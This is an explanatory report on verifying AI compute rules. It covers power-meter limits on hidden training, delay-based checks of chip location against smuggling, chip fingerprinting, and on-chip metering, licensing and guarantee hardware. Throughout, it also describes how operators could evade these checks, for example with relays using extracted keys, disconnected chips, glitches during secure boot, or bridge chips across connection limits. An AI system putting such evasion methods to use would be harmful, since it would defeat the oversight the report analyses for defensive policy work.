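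A data centre may also install equipment to smooth its power demand and protect the electricity grid. This could hide the rhythm of training from a power meter at the building's entrance, so the verifier would need a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips. If that equipment is inside the racks, the meter has to be there too.

The method is most useful where the rules ban all training. If the rules allow small models to be trained, the program will detect that training too, and it doesn't show whether a run is above the legal threshold.

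### How much computation a power meter can miss

A verifier could try to estimate the size of a run from the total energy the chips used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work such an estimate could miss. The estimate is difficult because the energy used per operation varies. In their measurements on an A100, 8-bit operations used as little as 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and 32-bit operations as much as 19.5. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values being multiplied.

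The energy reading therefore allows for some hidden work:

**Hidden operations ≤ (D × U + O) ÷ M**

D is the number of declared operations, U is the uncertainty in the energy each one used, O is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for anything besides calculation, and M is the least energy a hidden operation could need. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

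The worst case for the verifier is a chip whose declared work uses 42 per cent of its capacity, or about 131 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation comes to about 143 watts. The chip's other power use adds 41 watts of uncertainty, for a total of 184 watts. At 0.51 picojoules each, that could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second.

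This is 1.16 times the chip's capacity for 16-bit work, which is possible because the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. The figure is an upper limit that assumes everything favours the operator. In a test on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have used.

A verifier could reduce the limit to about 0.34 if it reran the declared work on its own hardware and knew the speed of the operator's chip. Without a trustworthy way to measure that speed, the limit would stay near 1, and no such method is ready to use. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the limit to 0.059 by also assuming that the hidden work consists of realistic neural-network calculations, which need about five times as much energy per operation, and that the chip is never cold and unused.

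They measured single chips and don't claim that the limit applies to a whole data centre. If the limit of 0.059 did apply, 100,000 A100s could still perform up to 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> hidden operations in a year, nearly six times the European threshold.

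## Checking where a chip is

A verifier can put a power meter in a data centre only if it knows that the chips are there. Export officials have the narrower problem of finding out whether a chip sold to an approved buyer has ended up in a forbidden country. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

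The leading proposal for checking a chip's location remotely is delay-based location verification, which measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the response time limits how far the chip can be from the sender.

### How a quick reply limits the distance

The verifier runs trusted computers in known places, called landmark servers. A check has three steps:

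1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which includes a new random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a key that its manufacturer stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The operator can't prepare an answer beforehand because it can't predict the number, and the signature shows which chip answered. The time gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server:

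**Maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed**

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km.

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Suppose a chip's paperwork gives its location as Kuala Lumpur, but a smuggler has installed it in Shenzhen, about 2,540 km away. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25.4 milliseconds for the chip's reply, even over a straight fibre cable between the two cities. A chip actually in Kuala Lumpur might reply in 5 milliseconds, which would prove that it was within 500 km.

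An operator could beat the fibre limit by using microwaves or some newer hollow-core fibres, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. A cautious verifier would therefore use the vacuum speed of about 300,000 km per second, which allows 150 km of distance per millisecond of round-trip time. At that speed, a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 16.9 milliseconds.

| Reply to Kuala Lumpur | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
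|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,880 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the verifier would need a reply within 12.5 milliseconds to rule it out as well.

The time the chip spends signing also counts towards the round trip. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, the fibre limit loosens by 1,000 km. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an operator that found a way to sign faster could use the saved time to hide extra distance.

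### Why a slow reply proves little

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence of a chip's location. A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, because an operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away, that the network is busy or that the operator has added a delay.

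The check lets an honest owner prove that a chip is outside China, but it can't prove that a chip is in China. The rules would therefore have to require owners to produce a quick reply or explain why they can't.

Internet traffic waits in queues and rarely takes the shortest route, but both only add time, so the verifier can repeat the check many times and keep the fastest result. One quick reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur is enough, even if 99 others are slow. Repeating the check doesn't help the smuggler in Shenzhen, because none of that chip's replies can arrive within the time limit.

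Server placement matters more. The verifier needs landmark servers close to the approved data centres, but doesn't need any in China. Some approved sites may be close to China's border, though. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out on the strict limit, and signing alone could take longer than that.

A verifier could get tighter limits by assuming that signals travel at the slower speeds typical of the public internet, but an operator could evade those limits with "dark fibre", a private cable free of other traffic. Signals on dark fibre can easily exceed a speed estimate based on ordinary traffic, though not the fibre limit.

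### From internet users to AI chips

In 2015, AbdelRahman Abdou and his co-authors published one of the academic methods for locating internet users by delay. It checks whether a user is really inside a claimed region, which a gambling or film website might need to know. Because people can easily disguise their internet address, the method times messages between the user's device and servers around the region.

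In their 2024 proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne compared three ways of locating a chip:

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chip works out its position from GPS satellites | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, which may not reach indoors anyway |
| The chip reports nearby phone masts or wifi routers | 50 to 500 metres | It needs an antenna, and the signals are insecure |
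| Landmark servers time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 km | It is imprecise and needs well-placed servers |

Brass and Aarne preferred the least accurate method because it is the hardest to fake, and an export official usually needs to know only which country a chip is in. They distinguished this anti-smuggling problem from the harder one of finding a chip that could be anywhere. A verifier has to estimate such a chip's position from several delays, and an operator can distort the estimate by slowing some of the replies. One quick reply to a well-placed server is enough to rule out a forbidden country.

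Internet addresses are also poor evidence of location. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom through monitoring software that outsiders could reach. But Lava couldn't tell where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

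Brass and Aarne thought that software alone could probably verify the location of existing chips, and that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a much higher estimate from the same think tank of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even the higher figure is only about 4% of the value of a single $300 million smuggled shipment.

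Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which can already sign statements about its identity. Owners could therefore add the check with a firmware update, without waiting for a new generation of chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Nvidia has developed its own software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

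### How accurate it has been

Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented machines. In their first attempt, a machine in Sofia timed messages to 30 reference computers around the world. The tightest limit they could set was 3,168 km. This ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but Reykjavik remained as plausible as Sofia.

They got much better results in the other direction, when 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide volunteer-hosted network, contacted a machine containing an Nvidia B200. One probe recorded a time that was impossible for its registered position, so they discarded it. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre where it was supposed to be. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that probe at fibre speed, or within about 118 km at the strict limit, the speed of light in a vacuum.

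For a V100, an older Nvidia chip, 167 probes gave a position within 270 km of the declared site. The nearest usable probe was farther away, and its limit was 298 km. This is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always to tell which side of a border a nearby chip is on.

The probe with the impossible time was probably registered at the wrong location, and Alpay and Alpay caught the mistake only because the other probes' results conflicted with its result. A regulator would therefore have to know exactly where its landmark servers were. It would also have to protect them, because an operator that could secretly move one closer to its chips would get quick replies from chips in the wrong place.

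These tests also involved machines whose owners weren't trying to cheat, and the quick replies came from the machines' network connections, without a signature from the chip. The tests show how precisely delays can locate a cooperative machine, but not whether a smuggler could fool the system.

### Relays and stolen keys

The obvious way to fake a chip's location is to leave a decoy in Kuala Lumpur while the real chip is in Shenzhen. If the decoy forwards each challenge to the chip, the reply arrives too late because of the extra distance. To reply in time, the decoy must answer the challenge itself, which requires the chip's key.

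Nvidia's current chips don't fully protect the key from someone who owns the hardware. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attacker with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope might be able to extract the key. An ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign every challenge within about a millisecond while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

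The attack is expensive, and each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat it for every chip. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that tamper-proof hardware would be more secure, but argues that even without it, faking the locations of the many thousands of chips in a large data centre would be difficult. This is a good argument where commercial smugglers are concerned. It is weaker for a state with a well-equipped laboratory, and it would fail for anyone who found a software flaw that exposed many keys at once.

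### Recognising a chip by its physical quirks

Tee and Happel try to remove the need for a secret key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and the small differences affect how fast each part works. Their program uses these differences as a fingerprint.

An H200 has 132 processing units. The program makes them race to read and increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. Each challenge contains a seed, a number that determines which part of each unit joins the race and how long it waits first. The same chip therefore gives a different fingerprint for each seed.

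Before the chips go on sale, the manufacturer or verifier would record each one's fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark server would send one of those seeds, check that the fingerprint matched, and time the reply. The server would use each seed only once so that an operator couldn't reuse an old answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip for each of two seeds, which gave 480 fingerprints. They used eight of the ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

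They presented the work as a proof of concept, and it is promising. But a real system would have to handle millions of chips rather than 24, and chips may change as they age, warm up or travel. Registration could also be slow. At eight runs per seed, recording enough seeds for a weekly check over five years would take about 1.7 hours per chip.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, more than a hundred times as long as a signal takes to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back. An operator that made the program run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the journey. Tee and Happel recognise that operators might speed up the program by rewriting it or by running the chip above its normal speed. Before a fingerprint could replace a signature in a delay check, it would have to run much faster or its running time would have to be much harder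 to change.

Alpay and Alpay instead fingerprint a chip by measuring how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of the chip's memory. Their program stores a summary of these timings with the network measurements in a small file, called a "topology certificate", and protects its contents with hashes. They designed the program for cloud customers who want to check what they are renting, so it needs no special access and no key from the manufacturer.

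The measurements were stable, with a typical variation of 0.025 per cent of the average reading time on a gaming card that ran at full load for six hours. They also differed by type of chip. The H200's processing units formed two groups of 66 and the B200's formed two groups of 74, while the V100 showed no such division. A verifier could use these differences to catch an operator that had substituted a cheaper model.

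Alpay and Alpay report 100 per cent accuracy in telling chips apart by their fingerprints, but they tested two different products, with 170 and 188 processing units. A verifier looking for smuggled H200s would need to distinguish two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that such fingerprints can do this.

Alpay and Alpay also argue that the fingerprint prevents relays, because a decoy can't reproduce the real chip's memory timings. But their experiments measured the network timing and the fingerprint separately, so a decoy could have answered the network probes while a distant chip supplied the fingerprint. The hashes would show that nobody had altered the file afterwards, but not that both measurements came from the same machine.

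### Chips that don't answer

A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, which is much easier than extracting a key. Landmark servers would then get no reply. In practice, a verifier would probably detect most smuggling from missing replies rather than slow ones.

Checking where chips are would require a register of the chips that should answer and a way to tell smugglers from honest owners whose chips are silent. Some companies and governments keep sensitive systems offline. Other chips are still in warehouses, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based checks reveal little about them.

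Chips also stop responding when they break. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 45,000 out of ten million chips would stop responding each year from breakage alone, about a hundred times the number of inspections that CNAS proposed in 2023. A verifier could ask owners to keep broken chips for collection and concentrate on cases in which many chips stop responding at the same time.

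Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach that might help with offline sites. Neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they can still reach each other, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to take any of them. These checks show that the machines are together, but not where they are.

Even a perfect delay check can only detect a problem. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news article, notes that the method reveals smuggling after it has happened and can't disconnect the chip. Brass and Aarne mention the possibility of chips that stop working, or work more slowly, if nobody can verify their location. That would penalize smugglers whose chips don't respond to the check, but also honest owners whose networks fail.

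### Replies, inspections and promises

The proposed Chip Security Act in the United States would allow chips to be checked through inspections, company statements or timed replies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The company statements, also called "attestations", are an owner's word about where its chips are, not cryptographic messages from the chips. Avellar and Grunewald add video inspections.

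| Check | What the verifier learns | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Where the owner says the chips are | Lie |
| Video inspection | What the camera shows | Stage the scene or generate it with AI |
| Physical inspection | What is at the site that day | Display replicas |
| Timed reply | Whether something with the chip's key is near the server | Steal the key |

Each method has a weakness that another can make up for. Non-working replicas, which BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* also warns about, can fool an inspector, but they couldn't sign a challenge, so a timed reply would expose them. An inspector can visit a site that has no internet connection, where the timed check wouldn't work. Company statements are easy to collect, but they add little where smugglers are already willing to falsify shipping documents.

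In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that timed replies and physical inspections were the two best of these methods. A companion cost-benefit analysis, summarised in CSET's *export controls*, concluded that timed replies were more cost-effective than inspections, and that the best system would probably combine timed replies with a few inspections.

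Earlier estimates also suggest that landmark servers would be cheaper than inspections. The random inspections that CNAS proposed would cost roughly $24,000 each. At the highest IAPS estimate, landmark servers would cost about $12.50 a year for each of the million chips in CNAS's example, and could check all the connected ones repeatedly. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of using the servers, because it leaves out the staff needed to follow up when chips didn't respond. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the timed replies first, and sending inspectors or asking for video only when something looks wrong.

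The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The basic method is not new, and the H100 demonstration and Alpay and Alpay's measurements make it hard to argue that it is infeasible for ordinary connected data centres. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because Alpay and Alpay located only a few cooperative machines, while a national system would have to check very large numbers of chips, some of them belonging to people with a strong reason to cheat.

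## Chips that report on their own use or enforce rules

A chip that can sign a reply to a landmark server could also sign other statements, such as how many operations it has performed or which program it is running. With further changes, it could stop working if its owner breaks a rule. Researchers call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) already discussed two components of such mechanisms, security features for machine-learning hardware and precise measurement of compute, as ways for developers to support their claims.

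### What current chips have

All the proposals depend on a hardware root of trust, the small part of a chip that must be genuine for the rest to be trusted. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the root of trust in Nvidia's H100 consists of secret keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot lets the firmware run only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. Some chips also reject old firmware, which may have known flaws.

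Confidential computing protects data while a chip is processing it. The chip runs the program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't look into. Cloud companies offer this to customers who don't want the provider to see their data. An auditor could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions.

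*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Nvidia's version was still an early release that worked only within a single server. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support jobs spread across several chips. Ansari listed the single-server limit in April 2026 but took it from a 2025 report, so that listing is weak evidence about newer chips.

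Enclosures protect the hardware itself. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, and a tamper-resistant one is hard to open. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect an intrusion and then responds, for example by wiping the chip's keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices had the highest rating under the main US standard for such protection, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. AI chips are harder to enclose because they draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to release that heat while still keeping probes out.

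| Component | What it does | In the H100? |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Holds the keys that identify the chip | Yes |
| Secure boot | Blocks firmware without a valid signature | Yes |
| Attestation | Signs statements about the chip and its firmware | Yes |
| Confidential computing | Hides data and programs from the owner | Yes, but not across a large cluster |
| Performance counters | Count operations, memory use and traffic | Yes, but the user can reset them |
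| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Wipes keys or disables the chip after a break-in | No |

The proposals differ in how much they ask of these components, and in whether the chip only reports or also acts.

| Proposal | What the chip records | Who receives it | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Operations, clock cycles or energy | Regulator or auditor | The verifier investigates |
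| Workload certificates | The code, data and results of each job | Auditor, or software that reports only whether the job complies | The verifier investigates |
| Connection limits | Which chips it communicates with | The other chips, and possibly a regulator | The chip refuses the connection |
| Renewable licences | Work done under the current licence | Stays on the chip | The authority withholds the next licence, and the chip stops or slows down |
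| Flexible guarantees | Depends on the rule | Whoever the owner or the law allows | The verifier investigates, or the chip blocks the job |

### Metering

A metered chip would count its own work and sign the total, which a regulator could compare with a compute threshold. The H100's counters already track operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But these counters are meant to help programmers find slow code, and users can reset them to zero, so a regulator could not rely on them.

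The meter would also have to keep its total when the power goes off. O'Gara and colleagues explain that flash memory can store the total but is slow and wears out, so the chip can't save after every operation. Instead, the chip could save once an hour and use a capacitor to power a final save if the electricity fails. Without the capacitor, an operator could cut the power just before each save, which would hide about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per H100 each time at 40 per cent utilisation.

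Clock cycles are easier to count securely than operations, and they give a rough measure of how much computation the chip has done. But a verifier that counted only cycles could be wrong by a factor of two, depending on whether the chip used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

Ansari, of the University of Chester, compares three designs. The first adapts the existing counters, which would be cheapest but least secure. The second spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand blocks, at about 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be bigger to withstand attacks that measure or disturb a chip's power supply. The third puts a separate monitoring processor in an enclosure. Ansari suggests using adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors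 for international agreements.

A meter shows how much work a chip has done, but not which model the work was for. To check a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's, a verifier would have to add up the readings from as many as 16,000 chips and confirm that the operator had left none out.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose certificates that record what a chip computed and how much. The chip would run system software that the verifier had checked, and this software would log traces of the chip's activity for confidential analysis.

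The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on something similar with existing confidential computing. In EQTY's design, keys in the server's main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start. A temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can confirm that the operator ran that software on that data. The operator could still run a secret job without the logging software, so the verifier would also need to know that the declared jobs account for all the chips' time.

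*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how certificates from many chips could be combined without exposing the details. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to a model. Each group issues a signed certificate, and the chips combine the certificates into a total of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The final certificate needs to state only that the total is below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a regulator would not learn the exact total or how the operator had divided the work.

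The receipts have to track each intermediate result from chip to chip, or some operations might be counted twice. They could also miss computation done elsewhere if its results enter as ordinary input, as when an unmonitored model writes training data for the monitored one. The paper describes this problem as open but probably solvable.

Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually give a verifier the smallest margin of error, but they list several unsolved problems. The verifier's software would have to work out what a job does even if the operator wrote the code to hide it. The verifier would also need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design, because a hidden change could make every certificate worthless.

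### Limits on connections between chips

A chip that restricted its connections with other chips could prevent its owner from building the large, closely linked cluster that a big training run needs, even if nobody monitored what the chip computed.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit connections between chips. In a "fixed set", a group of chips can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip that tries to connect, and stops accepting connections when it reaches a limit. Only a regulator or another trusted body could raise the limit.

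Encryption could enforce either version, because a chip without the right key couldn't read data from the others. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but it would probably need similar circuits for the faster links between AI chips. Chipmakers have their own reason to add these circuits, since encrypted links also make it harder to steal a model during training.

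One proposal, which came out of a request for comments by the US export-control agency, would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. At that rate, sending a copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights would take about 13.5 minutes, which is too slow for ordinary training, in which chips exchange results about once a second. But the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 across distant sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can match the best models. If they can, a limit of this size would do little to stop large training runs.

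An operator could also tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between groups that train on different data. The bridges would pass averaged updates between the groups. This would be much cheaper than tampering with every chip. A fixed set also needs a secure way to accept replacements for chips that break.

### Licences that expire

Under "offline licensing", a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence, which is a signed message permitting a certain amount of work. When the chip has used up this allowance, it shuts down or slows down. A RAND report that Ansari cites suggests slowing it to 1 per cent of normal performance. Intel already sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks functions of its processors when the customer buys a licence.

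An expiring licence is more reliable than a remote command to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. To stop a chip that needs a licence, the authority only has to withhold the next one.

O'Gara and colleagues describe protections against the simplest ways to cheat. The chip permanently stores the authority's public key, so it can recognise a forged licence. Each licence names one chip, so it won't work on another. It also has a serial number, so the chip won't accept it twice. An expiry date would stop owners from stockpiling licences, though the chip would then need a secure clock.

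A licence for 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. An operator with 16,000 chips would need 16,000 licences for each 29-day period, and together they would allow 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the European threshold. Limiting each chip's work therefore doesn't limit the size of a model, and the authority would need other evidence to decide which operators should get licences.

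Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a licence only after auditors have received evidence of how the operator used its chips. They think modified firmware might make this possible on existing chips, but it would probably require substantial help from the chipmaker, which must sign the firmware.

### Flexible guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, combines all these functions. It puts a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, and seals both in an enclosure. The processor can read and encrypt everything that enters or leaves the chip, and sign claims about it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

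The design is flexible because its owners or governments can choose how much it enforces:

- **Verification only.** The owner uses the processor to prove claims, and the chip never blocks a job.
- **Binding commitments.** The owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and can't cancel it early.
- **Imposed rules.** The chip blocks forbidden work, such as any operation that would take a training run past a compute limit. Changing the rules might require signatures from several governments.

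To keep the rules current, a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The rules could also apply to a model after training. For example, the processor could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could run the model, with its safeguards switched on.

Dalrymple's original, more radical idea was that chips would enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. He and his co-authors concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't determine whether someone looking for software flaws means to repair or exploit them, and nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to check. The hardware would also have to be almost flawless from the start. Early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and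 locations.

The less radical version has gaps too. An operator could train several networks separately, each below the limit, and use a program running outside the monitored chips to send each question to the most suitable network. According to the paper, this would probably produce a weaker system than one large network, so regulators could compensate by lowering the limit, though nobody has measured how far they would have to lower it.

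Petrie and Aarne looked for a quicker way to build the guarantee processor and favoured using the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern cards can handle 100 gigabytes a second, already contain programmable processors and can read an AI chip's memory. Companies can also replace the cards, as Amazon does in its servers that use Nvidia chips. One existing prototype takes the simpler approach of measuring the chip's power use.

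### How close the proposals are to use

O'Gara and colleagues conclude that many of the components already exist in ordinary computing, but that engineers built them to withstand different attacks. Trusted execution environments, for example, are not secure enough when the operator is the suspect and has unsupervised access to the chip. They suggest that a secure meter and a small signing circuit may be enough for some purposes, which would avoid the slowdown from full confidential computing. They prefer mechanisms that engineers can add to existing chips, but they don't rank the proposals.

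Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms, some of them administrative, and rates each on a four-point scale adapted from the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registers |
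| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, flexible guarantees, off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Connection limits built into chips, training runs that several parties must approve |

All seven monitoring mechanisms except on-chip metering are deployable or near-term in at least one form. Ansari argues that a treaty would depend most on metering, proof of training and shut-off functions, all of which still need research.

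Ansari based these ratings on literature published between 2022 and 2026, without testing any of the mechanisms, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. This is a sensible way to compare so many ideas, but it can hide important differences. Proof of training is in the group without working prototypes, although researchers at Toronto and Stanford have run versions of it on small models. Automatic recognition of training is rated deployable because of its 95 per cent accuracy with cooperative users, which is little evidence of how well it would detect an operator trying to hide training. The broad conclusion doesn't depend on these cases, since no source Ansari reviewed describes a finished meter that could withstand a hostile owner.

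### When the owner is the attacker

Confidential computing is meant to protect cloud customers from the cloud company's staff and from each other. Under a compute rule, the potential attacker is the machine's owner, who can take the machine apart. In one common attack, someone briefly disturbs a chip's power supply just as secure boot checks the firmware's signature. The check can then wrongly succeed, and the chip runs altered firmware. An owner who extracts the chip's signing key can forge meter readings and certificates.

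In 2025, university researchers used attacks such as TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from widely used confidential-computing hardware. Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed the protection to stop such physical attacks. That response is reasonable for customers who trust the data centre's guards, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the data centre's owner, because the owner has physical access to the servers.

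Ansari replies that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Commercial firms would mostly attack the software, and signed firmware can stop many of those attacks. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state. It may therefore be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals on nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne point out that seals and cameras would be fairly simple to adapt, and that data centres usually have cameras already.

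This reply is strongest for metering, because an operator hiding a large run would have to falsify the readings of thousands of chips. It is weaker for connection limits, where a few altered chips could act as bridges. It also fails if a state inserts a hidden flaw at the factory, since every chip from that production line would have it.

### New functions, new weaknesses

A function that can read a chip's memory or switch the chip off is also a target for attackers. Someone who stole the licensing authority's signing key could license smuggled chips, and someone who took over the authority's servers could withhold licences from legitimate companies. The political dispute over "backdoors" in chips stems from the same risk.

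Petrie and Aarne would keep the guarantee processor small and simple, and publish its design so that outsiders could look for flaws. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree. This would make it harder for one manufacturer to cheat, but they acknowledge that adding processors may increase the risk of a single compromised one sabotaging the chip.

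False alarms could be expensive even without an attacker. If each chip's tamper sensor wrongly reacted once in a hundred years on average, an operator with 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 false alarms a year. If each alarm permanently disabled a chip, the operator would lose 1 per cent of its chips annually, more than twice the 0.45 per cent that data centres already replace. Wiping only the keys would cause less damage but could still interrupt a training run.

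### Old chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new functions to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones uncompetitive for the most advanced models. If chipmakers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the change would have been complete between late 2028 and early 2033. Ansari cites a similar earlier estimate of five and a half to eight years.

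Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade, so they also considered faster options. Software that uses existing confidential computing would be quickest, but an operator could run different software instead. Firmware is harder to replace, and a new network card or plug-in device could provide better security without a new AI chip. An owner could probably disconnect an added device more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so the device would need a good enclosure.

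Their estimate of when old chips stop mattering applies only to the most advanced models. An H100 will be as fast in 2033 as it was when new. If a law's threshold stays fixed, chips without the new functions could still cross it for as long as they work. Baker and colleagues therefore see an advantage in separate monitoring devices, which a verifier could obtain from a supplier it trusts and attach to old chips.

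## Combining methods to verify an international agreement

A timed reply can show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is running. Rerunning part of a declared job can show that the job was genuine, but the operator could still have other chips. A state that wanted to break an agreement would look for the check that was easiest to defeat, so Baker and colleagues treat a system of checks as only as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier had a 95 per cent chance of noticing a secret job at a known data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of noticing a hidden data centre, the state would build the hidden one.

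### What the checks have to achieve

The verifier has to find a violation before the other side can benefit from it. With 300,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take about 98 days, so an annual check could come too late. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking twice as often costs about twice as much. Diplomats would need days to respond to a violation, so detecting it a few hours sooner may make little difference.

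The checks also have to protect secrets, because an operator's records contain the weights, data and code that a rival would most like to steal. One proposal is a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and guards the chips so that the operator can't rig the results, while the operator guards the building and controls what leaves it. A program in the cluster checks the operator's files against the rules and perhaps outputs only a yes or no. Even if each check released a kilobyte, copying the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take 810 million checks, though a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal a valuable algorithm.

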